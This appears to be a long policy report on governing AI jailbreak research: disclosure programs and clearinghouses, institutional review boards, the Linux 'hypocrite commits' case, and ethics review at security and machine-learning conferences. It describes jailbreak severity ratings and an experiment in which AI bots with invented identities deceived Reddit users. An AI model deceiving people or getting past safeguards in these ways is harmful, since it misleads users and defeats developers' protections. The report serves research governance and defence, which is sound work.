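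CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. One of these, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply, throughout a conversation or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Depth matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps.

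In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale is similar in style to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It would make developers' ratings easier to compare, but developers could still apply it too leniently to their own models.

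### Anthropic's open cyber program

Anthropic opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call its terms much more open than usual. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic also promised to set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, it will immediately start adding temporary protections.

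The program pays nothing, which may limit who takes part. Recognition and the freedom to publish may be enough for academics but not for freelancers, who have to earn a living. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this program and the closed one for weapons to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. Another possible reason is that software companies can fix a vulnerability that a model reveals, whereas no similar fix would protect people from a nerve agent recipe. This could justify stricter secrecy about the model's answers, but not the rest of the ban.

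### FLARE-AI and an independent clearinghouse

Even if one company runs its program well, researchers still face a separate set of rules at every other developer. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that can pass AI flaws to CERT/CC, is meant to solve this problem. Researchers from six American universities released it as open-source software in July 2026. It is still at an early stage, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that it depends on developers choosing to respond.

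One long-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to handle the whole process. It would check researchers' identities and accept reports year-round. Outside specialists would help it judge whether a model's answer was really dangerous, using a scale that all the leading developers had helped write. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release statistics on jailbreaks and fixes.

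One objection to a clearinghouse is that it would be an attractive target for hackers, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models and examples of the harmful answers they produced. It could reduce this risk by deleting the harmful answers once specialists had judged them and keeping prompts only until developers had confirmed their fixes. Researchers would still have to trust it more than they trust any single developer.

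Its independence could also be doubtful, since the developers would pay for the rewards and help write the scale. They might push for it to rate most jailbreaks as minor. Fixed contributions, which a developer could not withdraw after an unfavorable rating, would reduce this pressure.

The clearinghouse also could not force anyone to fix a model. When an embargo ran out, it could do little more than announce that the safeguards fail and name the developers that had not fixed them, which a researcher can already do. That might embarrass a large company that sells to cautious businesses, but it would probably have little effect on a small developer that has already released its weights and moved on to other work.

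A government body would have more power, and the CNAS proposal would also let it authorize public disclosure. This could give officials a say over what researchers publish, which no government body routinely has now. Researchers outside the United States might be reluctant to send a working attack to the National Security Agency. An independent clearinghouse that shares its reports with CAISI would avoid most of these problems and still give officials an outside assessment of how serious a jailbreak is before they decide how to respond.

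## What institutional review boards cover and miss

A university's institutional review board (IRB) can stop a study of people before it starts, whereas developers and conferences mostly hear about an attack once it works. But IRBs exist to protect research subjects, and most attack papers are about models rather than people.

### What brings a study before a board

US boards follow the Common Rule, a policy shared by federal agencies and set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). It covers human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that universities generally require review of other human-subjects research too. A company that pays for its own jailbreak study usually does not have to seek review.

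Under the rule, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information. The researcher may do this by interacting with the person, as in an interview, or by changing the person's surroundings to see what happens. Using identifiable private information also counts, even if the researcher never meets the person. Private information includes things people share for a specific purpose and reasonably expect to stay private, so a user's conversation with a chatbot about an illness could qualify.

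A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It may invite specialists to advise it, but they can't vote. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. How closely it looks depends on the kind of study:

| Finding | When it applies | Who reviews the study | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not human-subjects research | Nobody meets the definition of a human subject | Nobody | Researchers type their own prompts into a chatbot |
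| Exempt | The study fits a listed category, such as an anonymous survey | Usually nobody, though some categories need a limited review | An anonymous survey of people who write jailbreaks |
| Expedited | The study is of a listed kind and poses no more than minimal risk | One or more experienced members | Researchers study the tactics of volunteers who try to make a chatbot break a harmless rule |
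| Full board | Other human-subjects research | A majority of members at a meeting must approve | Researchers study how volunteers react to graphic material |

Minimal risk means no more than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

### Why most attack papers need no approval

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, so a board will normally find that a study is not human-subjects research if the researchers write the prompts themselves and study only a chatbot's replies. That finding means only that the Common Rule doesn't apply. The board hasn't decided that the jailbreak is safe to publish, and it may not have considered who could misuse it. Authors who present the finding as ethical approval mislead their readers.

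A study that pays people to write attack prompts isn't always human-subjects research. If the team studies only whether the prompts work, a board could decide that the information is about the model. Comparing how novices and experts write the prompts, however, produces information about the people. Training-data extraction can also require review, because a team that makes a model reproduce a stranger's private emails has obtained identifiable private information. The study could be exempt if the same text was already on a public website.

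Even when a board reviews an attack study, the Common Rule directs it to ignore the main risk of publication. Under the rule, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (quoted in SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, 2022). If a team recruits ten volunteers and finds a universal jailbreak, the board can insist on a clear consent form, but it isn't supposed to consider what a fraudster might do with the prompt.

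SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends that boards consider a risk to people who are not research subjects if it is more than minimal and follows directly from the research or the release of its results. It says they should disregard harms that depend on a chain of later events. For example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of young offenders could stigmatize their families, and a board should try to prevent that. The possibility that politicians would respond by putting such families under surveillance is too remote for the board to consider.

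By this test, a board could object to a paper that printed a stranger's extracted emails, because publication itself would expose them. Fraud committed with a published jailbreak would probably be too remote to count, since a criminal would first have to find the prompt and decide to use it.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

The best-known case of a board missing an ethical problem in security research involved the Linux operating system, not AI. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip flaws into the Linux kernel, the system's core. Outsiders can propose changes to the kernel's code, known as patches, and maintainers decide whether to accept them. Wu and Lu emailed the maintainers three patches that appeared to fix small bugs but would have created more serious ones. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

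The Linux maintainers didn't know they were part of an experiment. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers explained that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) wrote that they pointed out the flaw and supplied a proper fix whenever a maintainer approved a bad patch, and that no bad patch entered the kernel. They kept the patches short to waste less of the maintainers' time. They hadn't consulted their IRB beforehand because they thought they were studying how a community reviews code, not the individuals who review it.

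The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading security conference, accepted the paper. The conference later said that the paper's reviews put it in the top 5% of submissions (IEEE S&P, 2021). One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

In November 2020 the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and people objected. Some, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, asked the conference to reconsider. Members of the core kernel team had apparently never heard of the study. The chairs told the authors to consult their IRB, which found that the work was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

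In April 2021 the same research group sent the kernel developers some poor-quality patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, assumed these were also sent in bad faith, and the Linux community banned the entire University of Minnesota from contributing. The university suspended the research the day it learned of the ban, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

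Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on April 26. They wrote that they had studied the Linux community without appropriate consent or approval, and that they didn't want other researchers to copy their method. Kernel developers still had to recheck 435 contributions linked to the university, according to *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* (Tom's Hardware).

### What the board got wrong

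IEEE S&P later examined the documents and concluded that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment. The conference's program committee couldn't agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it agreed that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, and that an experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. It also found that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims, noting that the maintainers had rejected the three bad patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the hidden flaws.

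The disagreement about human subjects depends on the word "about" in the Common Rule. The researchers clearly interacted with the maintainers, but a board could decide that they had only obtained information about a process. In *Ethics in CS research*, Jonker proposes a simpler test, under which a study involves human subjects if it wouldn't work without people reacting. By that standard the board was wrong, because the experiment depended on how maintainers responded to the patches. If the board had found that the study involved human subjects, the study could not have used the exemption for harmless behavioral experiments, which covers deception only if the subjects agree to it in advance.

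Some commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) thought it absurd to treat a bad patch as an experiment on humans. One pointed out that companies routinely send their staff fake phishing emails. Another replied that someone senior authorizes such tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. This suggests that the researchers could have asked the project's leaders to approve the experiment without warning the maintainers who would review the patches. Wu and Lu accepted in their withdrawal letter that they should have gone to the community's leaders first.

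Wu and Lu also concluded that researchers shouldn't decide for themselves whether a study involves human subjects. IEEE S&P regretted sending them to the IRB only after the experiment was over and the paper had been accepted. It now considers IRB approval not enough to show that a security paper is ethical, and it set up its own ethics committee for the following year.

### Where a board has a role in attack research

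Red-teamers may have to read or provoke disturbing material for hours at a time. Researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that work on subjects such as child sexual exploitation can cause psychological harm, and that published results can lead to harassment. If a study collects information about the red-teamers, such as how the work affects them, they are human subjects, and the board can require the team to warn them about the material and get their consent.

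When a research team hires red-teamers only to attack the model, they are workers rather than research subjects, and the board's responsibility for them is less clear. SACHRP recommends that boards watch for risks to research staff and involve whoever manages those risks at the institution. Canada's national policy similarly lets a board refer such concerns to another body. A freelance red-teamer may have no such body to turn to.

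USENIX fills part of this gap by requiring authors to explain how they protected their team's wellbeing and which risks remained. A team could let people skip a topic without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on the worst material, and use automatic filters so fewer people have to read every reply.

Boards also have a role when researchers study real users' conversations with a chatbot, for example to see how often people attempt jailbreaks. Such a study can be exempt if the researchers record nothing that identifies the users, never contact them and don't try to work out who they are. Removing account names may not be enough, because people often mention their jobs, home towns and illnesses.

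Tests on live services are harder to classify. A company isn't a living individual, so an IRB has no mandate to protect it from a large computing bill. USENIX still expects researchers to consider the provider's costs and the effects on other customers, and to scale down the test where they can. A board should be involved if the researchers study how people respond. For instance, a team might send an AI company's safety staff invented reports of a dangerous jailbreak to see whether anyone acts on them. That would closely resemble the Linux experiment, and the company's management could authorize it without telling the staff.

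### The Reddit persuasion experiment

Persuasion studies often involve deception, because people may react differently if they know they are talking to an AI. University of Zurich researchers tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with over 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their bots posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The bots' invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a counselor for trauma victims and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

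The researchers told the community about the experiment only after it was over, and the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so.

A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a Washington Post reporter, that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed plans for this project the year before. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

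Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee will be stricter in future, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*.

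Minnesota's board learned of its researchers' experiment too late to prevent it. Zurich's committee recognized the difficulty beforehand but could only give advice. An American IRB could have rejected the Zurich study if the Common Rule applied to it. Not publishing the study didn't help the forum's members, because the bots had already deceived them.

The Common Rule's exemption for harmless experiments suggests a better design. Researchers could recruit people for online debates and tell them beforehand that the study involves some deception. The volunteers would know that they were in an experiment but not which opponents were bots. They might argue differently from ordinary Reddit users, so the results would be less realistic, but nobody would take part unknowingly.

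Outside the United States, review may be optional, or compulsory only for research with certain funding. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues about having no access to a board and being unable to afford an external one. Some boards have a wider remit than American ones. According to SACHRP, Australia's national guidelines require committees reviewing animal-to-human transplants to consider public safety, because a new infection could spread beyond the patient.

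### The case for and against a wider remit

The Australian example shows that a board can consider catastrophic risks to the public when its rules tell it to. The Tuskegee study is a historical argument for doing so. The US government later paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had not been subjects but had probably caught syphilis from the men in the study. SACHRP notes that many boards already consider non-subjects and have experience judging risks to them. A board can also intervene before an experiment starts, when it is still easy to change.

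Few boards have the technical knowledge to review attack research. Judging whether to publish a jailbreak requires some idea of how quickly a developer could block it and whether people could get the same help from weaker models. A board could invite an expert, but the expert would have no vote, so members who didn't understand the subject would still make the decision.

Boards can also be slow. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that waiting three months for a board's reply was common. If a team already suspects a serious flaw, waiting that long to test for it would leave users exposed, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Researchers who want a quick answer may also tell the board as little as possible, which one interviewee had seen authors do.

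Michael Oakes had led IRBs for 20 years and was about to become the University of Minnesota's interim head of research. He called it misguided to put computing experiments through IRBs and wanted university departments to oversee them (Times Higher Education, *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021). The Linux Foundation wanted the university's review boards to ensure that people normally consent to experiments on them (Tom's Hardware, *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*). These positions are compatible if the IRB handles consent and a technical group handles other risks.

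Universities already have biosafety committees that review research on dangerous organisms, and IRBs can rely on their judgment. A similar committee for attack research could include people who understand AI models and advise on publication as well as experiments. Stanford has a separate panel for risks to society, the Ethics and Society Review. A separate committee seems better than asking IRBs to judge jailbreaks, which would require changing the Common Rule and add to what SACHRP calls "mission creep", the tendency to give boards ever more duties.

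Widening the remit of institutional review boards or creating a new university committee would still not cover most company researchers or people working alone. If universities became much stricter, some attack research might move to places with no review.

### Self-assessment questions and federated boards

In 2023, Reidsma and colleagues wrote guidelines for coordinated disclosure, in the form of self-assessment questions, that could help researchers who lack a suitable board. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the questions cover whether to do the research at all, whether attackers could exploit a public disclosure and how to reduce the risk to those affected. An independent researcher could work through them in an afternoon. Boards could also adopt them directly, which would help members who know little about security.

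The obvious weakness of a questionnaire is that researchers would be assessing themselves. Wu and Lu sincerely believed that their study didn't involve human subjects, and their answers might only have recorded that belief. The questionnaire would work better if someone outside the team read the answers.

Dirksen and colleagues proposed federated review boards in 2024. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a practical way to review a study's ethics early, building on the idea that researchers should register their plans before they begin. A few people with the right expertise could serve many universities if institutions shared such boards. The boards could also accept studies from companies and independent researchers, though someone would have to pay for this and nobody could force those researchers to apply.

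When a board approves a plan to test a chatbot before the work starts, it can't know whether the team will find a minor flaw or a universal jailbreak. The team would need to return once it had results, and the board would then hold details of an unfixed attack. The board could make a leak less dangerous by judging a general description of the attack without seeing the working prompt.

Neither proposal appears to be in regular use. Hantke and colleagues still describe both as suggestions, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that researchers seldom use the many other tools for thinking about ethics. The self-assessment questions would be easier to introduce, because a university or conference could add them to its existing forms without setting up a new organization.

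## Ethics committees and required ethics sections at security conferences

Security conferences have reviewers who understand attacks, unlike most university boards, and the conferences can refuse to publish a paper because of the harm it might do. The four leading ones are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). AI security was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers at NDSS in 2025 (NDSS Symposium, 2025).

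### From one sentence to a required analysis

When these conferences were small, the program committee, the researchers who choose the papers, could meet in one room and discuss every submission. Senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that ethics was then an unwritten part of reviewing, and that the committee's chairs kept an eye on it.

Hantke and colleagues analyzed 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from USENIX chairs and 37 review forms to find out when security conferences began to address research ethics in writing. USENIX Security was the first, with one sentence in its 2013 call. The Menlo Report was published in 2012, but no call mentioned it until IEEE S&P's did in 2022.

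| Conference | First mention of ethics in a call | Who examines flagged papers | Ethics section |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee, since 2022 | Required in 2025 and 2026, optional for 2027 |
| NDSS | 2015 | Ethics committee | Not required as of 2025 |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | Ethics committee, since 2022 | Not required as of 2025 |
| CCS | 2017 | Track chairs, who each oversee a research area | Not required as of 2025 |

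Conferences created ethics committees partly in response to the hypocrite commits paper and partly because submissions have more than doubled since 2020 and a whole program committee can no longer discuss each one. USENIX's first ethics committee was semi-formal. The chairs asked 15 experienced reviewers to look into any problems that others had raised.

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. This was a big change for most authors. Hantke and colleagues searched the papers published in 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board" and found them in only 28% of USENIX Security papers, the highest share at any of the four. A keyword search misses papers that discuss harm in other words, but there were probably too few of these to make such discussions common.

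In 2025, USENIX required authors to consider ethics but did not require them to follow its guidelines precisely. For 2026, it made a stakeholder analysis the default and asked authors to justify any other approach. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

In its call for 2027, USENIX made the appendix optional but strongly encourages authors to include one. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

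### The first-cycle rejections of 2025

USENIX communicated the 2025 requirement poorly. Shortly before the first deadline, its *Announcement and Call for Papers* listed an "extra page to discuss ethics considerations" among the year's main changes. In a later version, it described the discussion as "mandatory". Authors who read only the first summary could easily have thought USENIX was just offering them more space.

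According to Hantke and colleagues, the requirement surprised many authors, and the conference rejected over 20% of first-cycle submissions, mainly for lacking an ethics section. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) gives the program chairs' own figures. Over the whole year, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

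The two accounts agree if the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, since 245 would then be more than 20% of them. This is plausible, because 1,225 is about half of the year's total. The second cycle's rejection rate would then have been at most about 9%.

However, the chairs' figures do not confirm the reason, because they combine all violations of the submission policies, which also cover page limits, anonymity and formatting. The ethics section is a likely main cause because it was new, but a required statement about sharing artifacts was also new.

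This first check tested only whether a paper had the required ethics section, so the rejections don't show that a fifth of the papers described unethical research. A team could have warned every affected developer and still been rejected for omitting the section, and a few vague sentences could have been enough to pass without warning anyone.

For the second cycle, USENIX told authors to put separate ethics and open science sections, with fixed titles, immediately before the references. Confusingly, the instructions also let authors discuss ethics in the main body. Rejections still fell by more than half, which suggests that many first-cycle authors had misunderstood the rules or never seen them.

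### How a committee reviews a paper

Suppose a team submits a paper about a universal jailbreak without mentioning whether it told the developer. A reviewer who notices the omission flags the paper on the review form. One or two members of the ethics committee then read the paper and send the authors questions through the submission website. If the authors reply that they reported the jailbreak months ago, the committee may take no further action. Otherwise, the committee makes a recommendation and the program chairs decide.

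In 2025, USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members, according to two of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed. This should work well for attack papers, because the technical member can estimate how long a fix will take and the philosopher can judge whether exposing strangers to the risk in the meantime is acceptable.

The procedure only starts if a reviewer notices a problem. In a study published in 2022, Doupé and other researchers interviewed 21 program committee members about how they judge papers. Nineteen mentioned novelty, and the next most common criteria were correctness, the quality of the evaluation and the writing. Reviewers may pay more attention to ethics now that conferences ask them about it, but they still have to find time for it alongside the technical review.

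Hantke and colleagues suggest that committees also check a random sample of papers that nobody flagged. A 10% sample would miss about nine in ten of the problems that reviewers overlooked, but it would let the conference roughly estimate how many there were.

Committees also start work after the experiments are over. Authors could once take ethics questions about their papers to an advisory service, but it closed for lack of interest. The authors who most needed advice may not have realized that their work raised any ethical questions.

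### The possible outcomes

Authors resolve many problems by giving an explanation or changing the text. If they can't, the chairs can reject the paper or, in some cases, publish it with a statement about the ethical concerns. Authors have to show that they dealt with ethical and legal concerns, and conferences reserve the right to reject a paper that gives too little evidence of this.

Authors who failed to warn a developer can still do so during the review, but they may have little time. In 2025, USENIX could ask these authors for a revised paper. It dropped major revisions for 2026, leaving at most two weeks for changes after a paper was accepted, much less than the 60 to 90 days' notice that Lent and colleagues recommend.

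The publication schedule can give the developer more time. Authors in the second cycle of 2026 received decisions 90 days before the symposium opened and their papers became public. In the first cycle, final papers were due only six weeks after the decision, and USENIX put them online after that. But authors in either cycle could ask USENIX to embargo their paper until the symposium opened. The embargo could also cover the title and abstract, which is useful if attackers could guess the method from the title. It could also keep the paper from registered attendees, who otherwise got access before the symposium. None of this helps if the authors have already posted a preprint.

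Publishing a paper with an ethics statement is more controversial. One example is the 2015 Encore paper, which measured web censorship in ways critics feared could endanger users in repressive countries. Supporters of the practice told Hantke and colleagues that a statement shows how the conference reached its decision and warns others not to copy the method. Opponents said that the practice sets a bad precedent and that many people will read a preprint without the statement.

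The choice between rejecting an attack paper and publishing it with a statement should depend on where the harm comes from. If the researchers disrupted a live chatbot during their tests, rejecting the paper won't undo the harm, but a statement may discourage others from doing the same. If the danger comes from a working prompt printed in the paper, a statement won't protect anyone, so the conference should require the authors to remove the prompt and reject the paper if they refuse.

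Rejection also has limits, because authors can submit the paper elsewhere. One researcher saw one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

### Rules for testing someone else's model

The appendix is now optional, but for 2027 USENIX still refers authors to its 2026 guidelines. Several of those rules apply directly to attacks on models.

Under its prompt disclosure rule, USENIX expects anyone who delays a report to show that the delay is in the interest of users or the public.

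Researchers who test hosted models have an incentive to delay reporting a jailbreak, because the developer may block it before they finish their experiments. Blocking it would inconvenience the researchers but protect users, so this doesn't justify a delay. A better reason would be that the team needed a few days to find out which other companies' models were affected, so that it could warn all the developers together.

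The rule on live services explicitly covers interfaces to models that are not otherwise public. Researchers should weigh the provider's costs, the effects on other users and the risk of corrupting the system, and look for safer methods even if these are harder to carry out. In the paper, they should justify the method they chose and describe the remaining risks.

For a jailbreak study, researchers could do most of the development on an open-weight model running on their own computers and send only the final tests to the hosted one. They could also limit the number of attempts. If a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p* and the researchers make *n* independent attempts, the 95% margin of error in the measured success rate is roughly

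1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If an attack's true success rate is 50%, 100 attempts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 attempts reduce it to about 1. The larger test puts a hundred times as much load on the provider. That may be worthwhile when comparing two similar defenses, but a team that only wants to show that a safeguard often fails doesn't need the larger test.

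USENIX has relaxed its rule on terms of service. In 2025, it asked authors who broke a service's terms to justify this in the paper. In 2026, it asked them to assess the risks to themselves and decide whether the violation was appropriate, but allowed them to leave some or all of the details out of the paper. Leaving out the details probably protects researchers, since a developer could use a published admission to close their accounts or sue them. But reviewers may then have no way to judge the decision.

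IRB approval doesn't replace this analysis. Researchers who study human subjects but have no access to a board should say so. According to Hantke and colleagues, CCS takes a similar position for 2026 and does not strictly require IRB approval, but expects authors to reason about ethics beyond what a board would ask.

### Sharing a working attack with reviewers

The rules on ethics can conflict with the rules on open science. For 2026, USENIX required authors to share their artifacts at submission so that reviewers could use them to check the results. It also made acceptance conditional on keeping those artifacts publicly available. Read literally, the rules obliged a team that gave reviewers a working jailbreak prompt to keep that prompt public.

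USENIX did not require authors to share attacks that people could misuse before defenses were in place. Its call for artifacts gave zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet, as an example of material that authors might be unable to share. Authors still had to share everything else, and they could ask the chairs in advance if they were unsure. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, failing to share artifacts could lead to immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance.

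A jailbreak team could therefore have withheld the prompt and released its scoring code, the number of attempts and redacted examples of the model's replies. Reviewers could then have checked the calculations but not whether the prompt worked. The exemption protected the public but weakened peer review, and a team with exaggerated results could have used it to avoid scrutiny.

It was also unclear how long the exemption lasted. The reason for withholding a prompt may disappear once a hosted model's developer blocks the method, but for an open-weight model it could last as long as people use existing copies.

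In its 2027 rules, USENIX now asks authors to give reviewers the artifacts if at all possible and to list those that will stay private. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact, without mentioning whether defenses exist. Only the program committee members assigned to a paper may use its artifacts, and they must keep them confidential.

Requiring authors to share artifacts with reviewers is a clear improvement for most attack papers, but it gives more people access to working attacks. Authors have to use anonymous links that don't track visitors, so they can't see who has opened a link or whether someone has passed it on. That may be acceptable for a prompt that produces fraud messages, but it is harder to accept for a universal jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon. USENIX gives confidentiality agreements and legal constraints as examples of reasons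 to withhold artifacts from reviewers, but its examples don't include danger to the public. Authors with a very dangerous prompt should ask the chairs before submitting, and could offer to demonstrate it without handing it over.

### Shared rules and the risk of over-regulation

Each conference sets its own ethics rules and often changes them, so a team whose paper is rejected may have to rewrite its ethics section before submitting elsewhere. Sri Ramulu and colleagues observe that the field still has no widely accepted standard and published ethics sections leave out much of what authors discussed. Newcomers therefore have trouble learning from earlier papers how others made difficult decisions.

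Hantke and colleagues propose a steering body to develop ethics policies that all four conferences, and others, could adopt. Each conference would still judge its own papers. They also considered a single committee to judge papers for all four. The 20 researchers they interviewed generally liked the idea, but some doubted that enough people could meet several conferences' tight deadlines, and it was unclear who would pay for the committee or be accountable for its decisions. A body that only writes shared policies would avoid most of these problems.

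Several of their other proposals would change how committees work, by adding outside experts such as philosophers and lawyers and having experienced members train new ones. Interviewees rated adding outside experts 4.6 out of 5 on average. They rated a badge for papers with especially thorough ethical analysis only 2.45, mostly because they saw no clear way to decide who deserved it. The interviewers had told this small group to ignore practical obstacles, so the scores are better evidence of what people would like than of what conferences could do.

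Hantke and colleagues also want conferences to publish anonymized accounts of papers they rejected on ethical grounds. This would be especially useful for attack research, because authors can normally see only accepted papers. Committees would need to write these accounts carefully, since explaining in detail why an attack was too dangerous to publish could reveal the attack. As a first step toward shared guidance, Hantke and colleagues have set up a public wiki of existing policies where researchers can discuss changes.

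They favor mandatory ethics sections with clearly defined exceptions. Every author would work through the four steps of USENIX's stakeholder analysis and could then certify that their paper needs no further discussion, so someone with a purely mathematical result wouldn't have to write a page about ethics.

But Hantke and colleagues also warn that if rules are too strict or complicated, authors may do the minimum, for example by having a language model write the section. One senior researcher compared this to complex password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. The 2025 rejections show a related danger, that authors who fear having a paper rejected over a heading may focus on the heading rather than the section's content.

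USENIX's 2027 approach reduces that danger differently. USENIX expects papers that use "established research approaches" to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. If a paper doesn't discuss ethics adequately, the conference may ask for more information instead of rejecting it immediately.

This is sensible for most security research, but it could let some dangerous attack papers through with little analysis. Researchers have published so many jailbreaks that a new one may look like an established approach, even if the model it works on can give far more dangerous help than earlier models could. For this reason, USENIX warned authors in its 2026 guidelines not to rely on precedent. A short checklist for every paper, with a full analysis whenever authors describe a new working attack, would address this without bringing back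 the full requirement for everyone.

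## Impact statements and ethics review at machine-learning conferences

USENIX required AI papers submitted to its 2026 symposium to be relevant to the wider systems security community, so a jailbreak paper that mostly explains why a model misbehaves may do better at a machine-learning conference. Machine-learning conferences also review ethics, but they began by asking authors how their research might affect society, whereas USENIX asks whom it affects.

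### From impact statements to a code of ethics

In early 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's largest AI conferences, announced that every submission must include a section on its broader impact. The section had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, quote the organizers, who wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications. Very theoretical papers could state that the discussion did not apply.

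Reviewers checked whether each impact statement was adequate, but NeurIPS did not reject papers for a weak statement alone. It reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, according to the call for papers quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020).

That year, the organizers sent a paper to a pool of ethics advisers only if a reviewer had flagged it and its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. These figures leave out papers already headed for rejection. A technically weak paper with a dangerous attack would have received no ethics advice, and its authors could still have posted it online.

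In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, regardless of its chances of acceptance. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the organizers report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. A common problem was that authors had attacked a publicly deployed system without adequately informing the organization responsible before publication.

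A draft code of ethics followed in 2022, and NeurIPS invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers that year (NeurIPS, 2022). NeurIPS adopted the code in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

NeurIPS no longer requires a section called "broader impacts", according to its answers to authors' questions (NeurIPS, 2025). Authors must still consider possible harms, which they can discuss anywhere in the paper, and they must complete the checklist. NeurIPS rejects papers without reviewing them if the checklist is missing. The checklist's questions are more specific than the 2020 requirement, but authors can answer them narrowly, as the persona-prompt team did with its "NA".

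### Who flags a paper and who decides

Under the NeurIPS (2026) conference handbook, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers) can flag a submission that may violate the code. Ethics reviewers then check whether the concern is valid, whether the reviewers missed anything and whether the authors have done enough about the risk, though the authors don't have to eliminate it. For a jailbreak paper, the ethics reviewers might recommend removing a working prompt or warning another developer.

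Program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases, but ethics reviewers cannot. The chairs can also revoke a published paper's status, inform the authors' institutions and share the authors' names with other conferences. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive and expects rejections to be rare. If a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews, so readers may never learn that a reviewer objected to releasing a prompt.

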